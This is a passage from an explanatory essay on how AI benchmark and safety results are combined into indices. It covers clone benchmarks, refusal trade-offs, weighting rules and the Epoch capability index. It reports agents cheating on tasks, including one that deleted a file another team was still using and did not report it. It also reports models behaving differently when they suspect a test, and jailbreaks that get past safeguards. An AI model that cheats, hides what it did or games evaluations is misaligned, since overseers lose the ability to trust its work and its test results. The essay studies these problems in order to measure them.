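| 100% | 1.95 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

Setting weights separately for each model worked better than equal weights in all 88 versions of the test. Lin and Lin designed these weights after seeing the failure and tested them mainly on exact copies, so the weights may work less well on messier data. But the problem they address is common. For a typical benchmark in the pool, only 36% of the models scored on it also have a score on the benchmark with the most similar description.

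Independent reruns reduce the bias from withheld scores, but they can also act as clones of benchmarks already in the index. Lin and Lin added Artificial Analysis's own results on 13 benchmarks that developers had already reported. Under equal weights, the share of the index based on those benchmarks rose from 33.8% to 44.1%. With weights set for each model, it rose from 33.7% to 35.9% when both versions of a benchmark had the same description, and to 39.4% when their descriptions were written separately. An index maker who knows that two scores come from the same benchmark can more simply split one weight between them, which leaves the share unchanged.

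### Does a stable ranking show that the pool is good?

Zhang and Hardt (2024) show in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* why it can be misleading to judge a pool by whether its ranking stays the same after small changes. They compare a suite to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some suites average the scores, while others use only the order in which each task ranks the models.

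Zhang and Hardt measure a suite's diversity by how much model rankings differ between its tasks, and its sensitivity by how far the overall ranking can move after changes that should be irrelevant. For suites that average scores, one such change is to replace some answers in a task's answer key with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on the task but should not change their order.

Suppose a change of this kind halves both mathematics scores in the two-benchmark example, to 25 for A and 37.5 for B. B is still better at mathematics and A at coding, but A now leads 52.5 to 48.75 because the mathematics gap is smaller than the coding gap.

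Suites that use only rankings avoid this problem, but adding a model can change the order of the others. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, in which a model earns a win whenever it beats another model on a task. Models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each, ahead of model 3. When a fourth model is added, the first three keep the same order on every task, but model 2 now leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16. This is because model 2 beats the fourth model on all nine tasks, while model 1 does so on only six. (The paper reports 17 wins for model 1, but the orders it lists add up to 16.)

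Zhang and Hardt examined seven suites that average scores and eleven that use rankings, and found that the more diverse suites were also more sensitive. A suite made up of copies of a single task is perfectly stable but has no diversity. A pool can therefore look stable because it is full of clones. If a developer added 50 copies of its best benchmark, dropping or altering any one entry would hardly affect the ranking. Stability is good evidence for an index only if the index also predicts results on benchmarks outside the pool.

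Zhang and Hardt adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 to show that no rule for combining task rankings can always meet three reasonable conditions: no single task dictates the result, a model that beats another on every task ranks above it overall, and the order of two models doesn't depend on any others. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) replies that the theorem covers every logically possible set of rankings, while real tasks may produce only sets with a certain structure, for which a consistent rule can exist. That may well be true of suites whose tasks mostly agree, but it is less reassuring for a large and varied pool, which includes many benchmarks because they may disagree.

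### Who decides what enters the pool?

Developers already have a lot of influence over which benchmarks qualify for a pool. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rate benchmarks instead of models. They collected 416 candidates from the technical reports of 117 models, then excluded those that had scores for fewer than three models or failed other checks, which left 158. Almost a third of a benchmark's final rating depends on how many capable models have scores reported for it, so developers can raise a benchmark's rating by reporting scores on it. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops its own models.

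Lin and Lin have a stricter requirement of scores from at least 15 model configurations, but one model can have several configurations. Their data from Artificial Analysis list GPT-6 Astra four times, at different effort levels. A company with four models in four settings each would have 16 configurations, so it could qualify a new benchmark without any scores from competitors unless the index maker also required scores from several developers.

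If the index equates scores, a company can't do much to lift its models above rivals' by adding a benchmark run only on its own models. A high average might mean that the models are good or that the benchmark is easy, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone. To gain an advantage, the company needs scores for rivals' models on the same benchmark. It can run those models itself, which costs money and gives it control over the test settings.

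A company that did this on a large scale could dominate an equal-weight index. If it added 50 clones to a pool of 148 benchmarks, the clones would have about a quarter of the total weight, and if it added 148, they would have half. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, study the same problem on social media, where a campaign can post one claim in thousands of different wordings. They extend the earlier method to any distance measure and prove a limit on the campaign's total weight that doesn't depend on the number of posts. The campaign can exceed this limit only by making its posts less alike.

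This guarantee is weak for a pool of benchmarks. The limit is the original weight of everything near the target, plus an allowance that grows with the square of the pool's size and with how much the clones differ. With 148 benchmarks, the allowance in the simplest version is about 44,000 times the clones' distance from the target, divided by the distance at which benchmarks count as unrelated. Unless the first distance is less than about 1/44,000 of the second, the allowance is at least the whole weight of the index, so the limit restricts nothing.

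The method may work much better in practice than the proof guarantees. Lin and Lin tested a version of it and found that exact copies of benchmarks moved models by an average of only 0.14 places when every model reported them. This was the best result among the rules they compared for general use. At 25% coverage, the average was 0.65 places, barely better than with equal weights, because this version's weights also did not vary from model to model.

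Sharing weight also creates a new way to cheat. Suppose A's developer gets nine new benchmarks into the pool, each with a description that closely matches the mathematics benchmark's. Each of the ten then has a weight of 0.1. If neither A nor B has been tested on the new ones, mathematics barely counts in their averages, and A leads by 77.3 to 61.4. Setting weights separately for each model prevents this, because benchmarks a model hasn't been tested on don't affect its weights.

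A developer could also disguise a clone by describing it as something new, so the index maker should write the descriptions, preferably after reading the benchmark's questions. In one of their comparisons, Lin and Lin had Claude Fable 5, one of the ranked models, write the descriptions that determined the weights. This is unlikely to have helped Claude, because the descriptions only covered what each benchmark tests and how, but competitors might object if a public index did the same.

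A larger pool should at least make it harder to train towards the index. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to move a model to the top of a leaderboard. They assumed that training on a task produces a perfect score on it and changes nothing else, which makes rigging look easier. The table gives the median number of tasks across all models, under three ways of combining the results.

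| Leaderboard | Average score | Median score | Average win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 16 | 23 | 44.5 |
| BBH (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 13 | 12 | 22 |

Win rates are the hardest to manipulate in this way, because a model has to overtake many rivals on many tasks. But they depend on which models are included, as in the nine-task example, so a company could try to change the order by releasing more models. HELM, an evaluation project, switched one of its leaderboards from win rates to average scores in 2025 partly for this reason. Equating appears much less vulnerable to this. When Lin and Lin added between 43 and 81 configurations from one developer, the order of the original models hardly changed (a rank correlation of at least 0.9999).

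However, clones offer little protection against training on benchmark answers, since a model trained on the answers to one benchmark can also answer its clones. New benchmarks make a pool harder to cheat only if they contain different questions.

An index maker can also divide weight according to where benchmarks come from. Lin and Lin tried this with documented families, in which one benchmark borrows questions from another or is a newer version of it. The correlation with hidden benchmarks was 0.852, slightly better than the 0.839 for weights based on descriptions, but the difference could be chance. An index maker could similarly make all benchmarks that one developer wrote or funded share a limited weight. This would reduce the influence of some good benchmarks, because AI companies build useful tests as well as flattering ones. But it would stop a developer from gaining influence just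 by publishing more benchmarks, provided that the index maker can find out who paid for them.

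## Can safety results be combined into one index?

The indices described so far assume that a higher score is always better and that benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. Both assumptions are reasonable for capability but often fail for safety. A model can improve on one safety benchmark by getting worse on another. One severe failure, such as useful help with a biological weapon, can matter more than thousands of good answers. On a test of dangerous skills such as hacking, a higher score means the model could do more harm.

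Developers have at least as much reason to report safety results selectively as capability results, so an index that included every safety result would be useful. But its maker would have to decide how much each kind of failure matters, and even weighting all results equally would be such a decision.

### One kind of safety or several?

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, examined whether safety benchmarks measure the same thing. They ran 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. For each benchmark, they used item response theory to estimate each model's "ability", meaning its tendency to give the answers the benchmark rewards. They then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that could explain the correlations between the eight sets of estimates. This step used the 134 models with a valid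 score on every item.

A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted the data poorly, with an error of 0.32 on a measure where researchers usually want less than 0.06. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. Sha and Zhao, using a somewhat different method, found that a single component explained 75.6% of the variation on the capability leaderboard they analysed.

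| Benchmark | What it rewards | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | refusal strictness |
| AHB | refusing harmful requests | refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests that look harmful | refusal strictness, in reverse |
| TruthfulQA | truthful answers | truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | truthfulness |
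| AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | handling health requests whose harm depends on context | contextual harm |

The evidence for more than one factor is much stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Some standard criteria favoured two, and the researchers say they can't cleanly decide between two and three. They also warn that the factor names only summarise which benchmark scores correlate.

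The "contextual harm" factor looks especially doubtful. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks graded by a program that searches answers for set phrases, so their scores may correlate partly because of the grading. Do-Not-Answer is also surprising, because it tests refusals but its scores behave more like those of a truthfulness test. An index maker who grouped benchmarks by stated purpose would have put it with HarmBench.

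### What happens when scores point in opposite directions?

Models that do well on HarmBench also tend to do well on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89), but they tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard (−0.77 and −0.67 for the two benchmarks). A cautious model refuses more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. The average correlation among the three benchmarks is

(0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67) / 3 = −0.18

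so when an index adds up their scores, much of what they have in common cancels out. Here are four invented models, with scores from 0 to 100. The last column flips the second score, so that it counts the harmless requests a model refuses instead of the ones it answers.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Plain average | Average after the flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
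| Strict | 95 | 40 | 67.5 | 77.5 |
| Lenient | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 42.5 |
| Discerning | 90 | 80 | 85 | 55 |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The plain average gives the strict and lenient models the same value, although they behave very differently. The flipped average separates them clearly because both of its parts measure strictness.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that flipping OR-Bench-Hard raised the average correlation among the three benchmarks from −0.18 to 0.78. It also made the combined score easier to estimate from a small sample. With 25 well-chosen items, the correlation with the full ranking rose from 0.79 to 0.96. With all eight benchmarks and 25 random items, it rose from 0.65 to 0.82.

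These gains in measurement are real, but they come from measuring something few people would want to maximise. In the invented example, the flipped average gives first place to the model that refuses everything. The plain average is statistically untidy, but it puts the discerning model first, which is probably what most users want.

The flip is therefore a value judgement as well as a technical correction. Refusing a harmless request counts against a model in the plain average and in its favour in the flipped one. The maker of an app for young children might accept many needless refusals, while a company that tests its own computer security would find them very frustrating. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that any combined score involves such a choice and recommend reporting the factors separately.

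Computing an index automatically could settle the choice without anyone noticing. When the researchers fitted a single factor directly to the individual items, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had loadings of about 0.9, while OR-Bench-Hard had a loading of −0.64. A loading measures how strongly, and in which direction, a benchmark follows the factor. If someone used this factor as a safety index, as the census researchers used an eigenvector, models would lose points for answering harmless questions, which would be a bad rule that nobody had chosen.

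An index can be useful even when its parts are weakly correlated. England's deprivation index includes crime and access to housing because they matter in themselves, whether or not they correlate with income. But the weights then need a justification from outside the data, and an index of all results is supposed to remove that need.

### Dangerous capabilities and missing scores

Some safety tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm if it didn't refuse. The simplest way to include them in an index is to reverse the scores, so that a model that can't answer questions about weapons gets full marks. This works badly if the index averages the reversed scores with scores from tests of safeguards, because risk is closer to the product of dangerous capability and weak safeguards than to their sum.

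Suppose model G can help with 80% of the dangerous tasks in a test, but its safeguards fail in only 5% of attempts. Model H can help with 10% of the tasks, and its safeguards fail half the time. The rough chance that an attempt produces useful help is

G: 0.80 × 0.05 = 4%

H: 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

An index that reversed both scores and averaged them would give G 57.5 and H 70, so H would look much safer although it is slightly more likely to help. The product is also crude, because G can do harder tasks and its help may therefore be far more dangerous than H's. If G's developer releases the model for anyone to download, people can try to remove the safeguards, so the 80% figure becomes the important one.

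An index should also treat missing scores differently when a higher score means a more dangerous model. Counting a missing capability score as zero gives developers a reason to publish. On a hacking test, it would give them a reason to withhold alarming results, because a zero would make the model look harmless. The index would have to fill the gap with a high score instead, which would make a weak model that nobody has tested look dangerous.

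### How much do the weights matter?

Even when a higher score is better on every measure, someone must decide how much each kind of harm counts. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots treat their users, with 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks. Of these metrics, 460 describe helpful behaviour, such as encouraging users to reason for themselves, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as claiming to understand a user better than the user's family does. One AI system played the user in conversations of up to six turns, and another decided whether the behaviour had occurred. Across 48,540 conversations, the ten models showed the helpful behaviour 68.7% of the time and avoided the harmful behaviour 53.1% of the time.

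The researchers combined the results in two ways. One gave every conversation the same weight, and the other gave every benchmark the same weight. The order of the ten models on helpful behaviour didn't change, but the order on avoiding harm did. These are the top five:

| Model | Harm avoided, equal conversations (%) | Rank | Harm avoided, equal benchmarks (%) | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
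| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4 | 1 | 63.3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3 | 2 | 58.5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3 | 3 | 58.6 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6 | 4 | 59.3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8 | 5 | 55.9 | 5 |

As with capability benchmarks, neither way of counting is neutral. A Stanford list of harms supplies 109 of the 349 metrics for avoiding harm, so it makes up 31% of the result when conversations count equally and 4% when benchmarks do. Two other benchmarks supply only one such metric each, and when benchmarks count equally, each of those metrics counts as much as all 109 from Stanford.

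Still, the changes in rank exaggerate the changes in score. With benchmarks weighted equally, less than a point separates second place from fourth. Terra also stayed ahead of Luna on avoiding harm whichever single benchmark the researchers left out. But Terra led by only 0.2 points on helpful behaviour, and Luna moved ahead there when they left out either of the two largest sources of metrics for avoiding harm.

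ImpactBench also provides some evidence for a single index. The models that helped most also tended to be the best at avoiding harm (a rank correlation of 0.94), so the conflict between the refusal benchmarks doesn't extend to all of safety. But the test covered only ten models. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, also judged the conversations, including its own, and another, Claude Sonnet 5, played the user. When several outside experts reviewed the same conversation, Luna agreed with the majority 83.3% of the time.

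The larger problem is that an overall result hides how each model did in specific areas. On ImpactBench's public website, Luna has an overall grade of B- but an F for promoting learning and skills, which a school choosing a chatbot would need to know.

### Can good results make up for a severe failure?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks and presents each one separately. The company writes the tests, keeps the questions private and says that it publishes every result, so developers can't withhold the bad ones. These are the results of three models on the three benchmarks it features most prominently, where lower is better:

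| Model | Chemical safeguards broken (%) | Biological safeguards broken (%) | Cheating on tasks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 | 8.0 |

All three benchmarks rank these models in the same order, so an average would rank them that way too. It would be much less useful as a measure of risk, because the percentages describe different things. For the chemical and biological tests, they give the chance that one attempt to get past the safeguards succeeds, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2.9% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. (Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests may never work.)

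The cheating rate is the share of runs in which an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, took an illegitimate shortcut. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. That is bad behaviour, but most people would accept many such deletions to prevent one successful request for help with a biological weapon.

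Minor cheating may matter more than it seems, though. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Giving cheating a low weight in an index because the tasks are trivial could therefore be a mistake.

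The cheating rate is also an average, over 25 scenarios. According to InternetUA, Claude Fable 5.2 has a rate of 4.1%. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4%, and so would a model that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A company using the first model could avoid that scenario once it knew which one it was, but the second model's occasional cheating would be much harder to guard against.

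An index maker can use other rules to stop good scores from offsetting a severe failure. The table compares three invented models by the percentage of their responses that are safe in each of four areas. The thresholds are 95% for weapons and 80% for each of the other three areas.

| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | 99 | 90 | 82 |
| Hate | 99 | 90 | 84 |
| Self-harm | 98 | 90 | 85 |
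| Weapons | 80 | 90 | 97 |
| Mean | 94 | 90 | 87 |
| Minimum | 80 | 90 | 82 |
| Meets every threshold | no | no | yes |

Each rule has a different winner. P has the highest mean, although it gives unsafe responses to a fifth of the requests about weapons, nearly seven times as many as R does. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, is supposed to give uneven results a lower score, but here it only lowers P's from 94 to 93.6. This is because 80 is about four-fifths of 99, even though a score of 80 means 20 times the rate of unsafe responses.

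The minimum puts Q first. Exact clones can't affect it, because repeating a score never changes which one is lowest. But it treats a weakness on privacy as seriously as one on weapons. It also discourages openness, because a new result can lower a model's minimum but never raise it, so a developer would gain by withholding any score below the lowest one it has published.

Thresholds let the index maker require higher scores where failures are worse. Only R passes, despite having the lowest mean. The drawback is that a model with 94.9% on weapons fails while one with 95% passes, and someone has to justify that cutoff. But people can see the cutoff and argue about it, and the index maker can set it before anyone has tested the models. A missing score can count as not passing, which removes the reason to hide a poor one.

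An index maker could also publish four separate grades and leave the comparison to readers. If A means at least 95%, B at least 85% and C anything lower, P would get a C for weapons and three As, Q would get four Bs, and R would get an A for weapons, a B and two Cs. Separate grades conceal the least, but they don't produce a ranking, and a developer could advertise only its As. For a buyer who wants a shortlist, it seems best to me to combine thresholds for the severe hazards with separate grades for the rest.

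### Why separate grades can be hard to publish

Thresholds and separate grades both need an accurate score for each hazard. The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, shows how difficult that is to get. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards, for example by presenting a harmful request as part of a story. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight downloadable models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. The share of unsafe responses was 11.08% when the models received the requests directly and 18.65% when the requests were disguised with known jailbreaks.

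The benchmark has a rule against letting one part of a response offset another. Graders score each response from 0 to 2 for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and separately from 0 to 2 for how much practical help it provides. If a model condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it, the condemnation doesn't reduce the score for practical help. Other rules, which can differ between hazards, turn the two scores into a verdict of safe or unsafe.

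MLCommons publishes each model's overall grade and each hazard's average result across all models, but it withholds each model's results on individual hazards. Readers can therefore learn that jailbreaks are especially effective for requests about violent crime and weapons, but not which model is worst at resisting jailbreaks on those topics.

One reason to withhold detailed results is that attackers could use them to choose a model. MLCommons expects never to publish weapons results for individual models. It does expect to publish individual models' results on child sexual exploitation in future, because child-safety experts said these would help organisations that deal with such crimes.

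The other reason is accuracy. MLCommons wants to publish such sensitive results only with a margin of error, which it can't yet calculate properly because its automated grader still makes too many mistakes. Even with perfect grading, a model whose true rate of safe responses to a hazard is 90% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, because there are only 24 requests per hazard.

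Noise of this size would undermine the rules that stop strong results from offsetting weak ones. If a model were truly 90% safe on all 11 hazards, its lowest score would typically be about 80%. With a threshold of 95%, the same model would have a 29% chance of passing on any one hazard, because it could give at most one unsafe response out of 24. Averaging over all the hazards reduces the noise, which is a good argument for an overall score, but it also lets strong results on copyright make up for weak ones on weapons. The better solution is to ask many more questions about the hazards that matter most.

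MLCommons also reports each model's resilience gap, the drop in its rate of safe responses under attack. This number can mislead on its own. A model that falls from 99% to 90% has a gap of 9 points, while one that falls from 70% to 68% has a gap of only 2, although the second model is far less safe in both conditions. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may be robust, may not have understood the disguised requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues therefore recommend reading safety results together with capability results, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

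### Do safety scores just follow capability?

An index of all safety results could also mostly measure capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues calculated a general capability score for each of many models, using the first principal component of their results on capability benchmarks. They found that this score correlated strongly with results on many safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no safety work and still announce progress on safety. Other tests didn't show this pattern, and more capable models were more dangerous when tested for knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

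Results from 2026 suggest that the link between safety and capability depends heavily on the kind of safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between truthfulness and refusal strictness. If TruthfulQA still tracks capability, an average of their eight benchmarks would mix capability with refusal strictness, which is largely unrelated to it.

Resistance to jailbreaks may improve with model size. In the MLCommons benchmark, the three smaller models had an average resilience gap of about 21 points. The average for all eight models was 7.57, which implies that the five larger ones averaged close to zero. Maple and colleagues call the difference tentative because they tested so few models.

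Cheating seems to depend more on the developer than on capability. According to Faisal, OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. InternetUA reports that several open models were among the worst, which would fit a link with capability, but that two commercial models, Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated even more often, in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs respectively. In ImpactBench, Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Claude Opus 5 on both helpful behaviour and avoiding harm, although Opus is Anthropic's more capable line.

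Whether a link between safety scores and capability is a problem depends on what the index is for. If a model gives fewer false answers only because it is more capable, its users still benefit, so a buyer has no reason to ignore the improvement. Someone who wants to know whether a company's safety research is working needs to compare the company's models with others of similar capability.

### Models that suspect a test

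Adding more results to an index reduces random error but not an error that all the results share. For example, a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. If this raises its score by 10 points on every benchmark, an average of 100 benchmarks will be 10 points too high, and so will the minimum.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tried to make their simulated users convincing and checked the conversations for leaked instructions, but they couldn't tell how often models had suspected a test. They also point out that a model that suspects a test could look less safe than it is, rather than safer, if it misbehaves because it thinks the situation is artificial.

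A model's answers to individual items can reveal some changes in its behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When models became more cautious on only some items, their answers formed improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. A statistical check flagged at least 80% of these runs, but also wrongly flagged 10% of normal models. When models became more cautious on every item, the check flagged only 35% of runs, and the researchers needed an earlier measurement of the same model to catch most of the others. They did not test models trained to avoid detection. An index maker who collects only total benchmark scores can't run the check, because it requires the answers to individual items.

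## What does a single capability number hide, and how can it be read?

Capability scores are easier to combine than safety scores, but the combined number still needs interpreting. In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, GPT-5 has an index value of 150 and Claude Fable 5 has 162.5. The scale's zero point and unit are conventions, so this 8% difference doesn't mean that Claude Fable 5 is 8% more capable. GPT-5's value is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on Epoch AI's scale (150 and 130) and 46% higher on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2.65 and 1.81), although both scales describe roughly the same gap.

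According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, an index value means nothing by itself, and the scale has no maximum. Unlike a benchmark score, which can't go above 100%, the index can keep rising as long as people write harder benchmarks.

### Are equal gaps really equal?

According to the FAQ, a 10-point gain should also, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that this is true only because the index assumes the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, rises from 50% to 73% and from 88% to 95% each count as one unit of ability. Lewis notes that other curves can fit benchmark scores just as well. With a cumulative bell curve, for example, the second rise would count for about a fifth less than the first.

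Lewis considers this a minor problem, because index values correlate at about 0.97 with plain ranks, so charts of progress look similar either way. He worries more that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. Suppose progress slowed, but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last. Models might still climb from 20% to 80% on each new test as quickly as before, and only the slopes would show that each climb was a smaller gain in ability. Estimating the slopes requires assuming that all benchmarks follow the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the scores can put models in order but can't measure the distances between them, so the order is safer to quote than the size of a gap.

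### Why do old values change?

The order can change too, because Epoch AI re-estimates every value when new results arrive. The table compares the September 2026 data with values that Epoch AI published in 2025, when the index used 39 benchmarks.

| Model | 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 145.8 | −0.4 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 147.1 | +2.8 |
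| Claude Opus 4.1 | 140.6 | 144.4 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.9 | +4.4 |

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 3.7 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. By September 2026 it was 1.1 points behind, although neither model had changed. New scores and benchmarks probably explain some of this. Epoch AI also used to list each setting separately, but now combines a model's best scores from all settings. (The 2025 values for o3 and the two Claude models are for their highest-scoring settings.) A contract or law that set a threshold at, say, 145 would have excluded Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and included it in 2026. Anyone who quotes an index value should therefore give the date of the data.

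Mistakes with the anchors can also distort the scale. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes one in the first version of Anthropic's own index. Anthropic gave the value 130 to the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI gives it to the June release of the same name. On Epoch AI's scale, the October release scores 134.3. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, the mistake would have stretched the scale by about 27%, so a model 5 points above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale would have appeared 6.4 points above it on Anthropic's. Anthropic corrected the error in its next system card.

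### What is a gap of ten points worth?

Ho and colleagues suggest measuring gaps in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", since many people have used both models. In the September 2026 data, this jump is 23.8 points, and Claude Fable 5 is about half a jump above GPT-5. OpenAI took 29 months to make the full jump, while Fable 5 came out ten months after GPT-5. The comparison gives users a feel for the scale, but Ho and colleagues admit that such impressions are vague. Nobody can infer from them which tasks a model two jumps ahead could do.

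Readers can also convert a gap between scores into time. Epoch AI estimates that the highest index value has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that. At the faster rate, 10 points take about eight and a half months. GPT-6 Astra's 2-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 equaled less than two months of progress.

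For a buyer, scores on familiar benchmarks are probably more useful than an index value. One can convert any index value into an expected score on a benchmark using the benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope. The actual scores in the 2025 data show how much the meaning of a gap depends on the benchmark. OTIS Mock AIME imitates an American school mathematics competition.

| Model | Index value in 2025 | GSM8K (%) | OTIS Mock AIME (%) | FrontierMath, tiers 1–3 (%) |
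| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2-7B | 98.4 | 17 | none | none |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92 | 1 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | none | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150.0 | none | 87 | 25 |

The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponds to 80 percentage points on the mock competition but only 24 on FrontierMath. Expected scores can also be badly wrong for a particular model. Falcon-40B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B had almost the same index value in 2025 (104.4 and 104.2), but Falcon scored 25% on GSM8K and Qwen 66%.

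### Can the index predict how long a task AI can do?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models with a measured time horizon and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (an R² of 0.85). Their equation, with the time in minutes, is

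time horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

This gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The horizon doubles whenever *C* rises by ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.19 units. Epoch AI estimates that it doubles with every 5 points or so on the current scale, but offered this only as a description of the data when it launched the index in 2025. If that rate still held, Claude Fable 5 could do tasks about 5.6 times as long as GPT-5 could.

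Most single benchmarks predicted time horizons less well, with a median R² of 0.62 across the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but it shared only about ten models with METR's data, and a high R² is much easier to get with so few models.

The same caution applies to the newer *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, which reports an R² above 0.99 between Anthropic's own index and time horizon. The post predicted a time horizon of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR couldn't have confirmed the second figure at the time, because its longest task took 30 hours and very few took more than 16. Both measures also rise with each generation of models, so they would correlate highly even if the link were loose among models released in the same month.

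Converting the index into hours doesn't settle how fast AI is improving either. The index rises in a fairly straight line while time horizons rise ever more steeply, but Lewis argues that both show essentially the same progress on different scales. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

### Which results does the number hide?

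Residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted scores, show some of what the index leaves out. Epoch AI's curves predict that a model with an index value of 150 will score 72% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. If it instead scores 60% and 70%, the residuals are −12 and +11 percentage points, which nearly cancel out in an average.

Neither residual is remarkable by itself, because if both benchmarks have a noise level of 0.1, scores typically miss the prediction by 9 or 10 points. A consistent pattern is better evidence. If a model beat its predicted score by 1.2 times the typical miss on each of five coding benchmarks, and the misses were independent, the combined result would be about 2.7 standard deviations from zero.

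Ho and colleagues found such a pattern in 2025. Claude models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, where models work out the location of a photograph, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than predicted and the Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google more on images. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a second dimension in benchmark scores, after general capability, and named it "Claudiness". Models that score high on this dimension are good at coding and weaker at other things.

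The release tables from autumn 2026 give a newer example. GPT-6 Astra was above Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch index, so the equation predicts a higher score for Astra on every benchmark. Astra led by 10 points on AutomationBench and by 12 on Terminal-Bench-Science in OpenAI's table. But Fable 5.1 led by 7.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, so the two models' residuals on that test must differ by at least that much. Some of that gap may come from the test settings, but a buyer who mainly needs answers to hard academic questions has a good reason to try Fable 5.1 despite its lower index value.

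Residuals can also show that a developer's announcement makes a model look better than its wider record does. This happens when the model's scores on the benchmarks in the announcement are well above what its index value predicts. The developer may have selected its best results or trained for those tests, and the residuals can't show which.

### Would several numbers be better?

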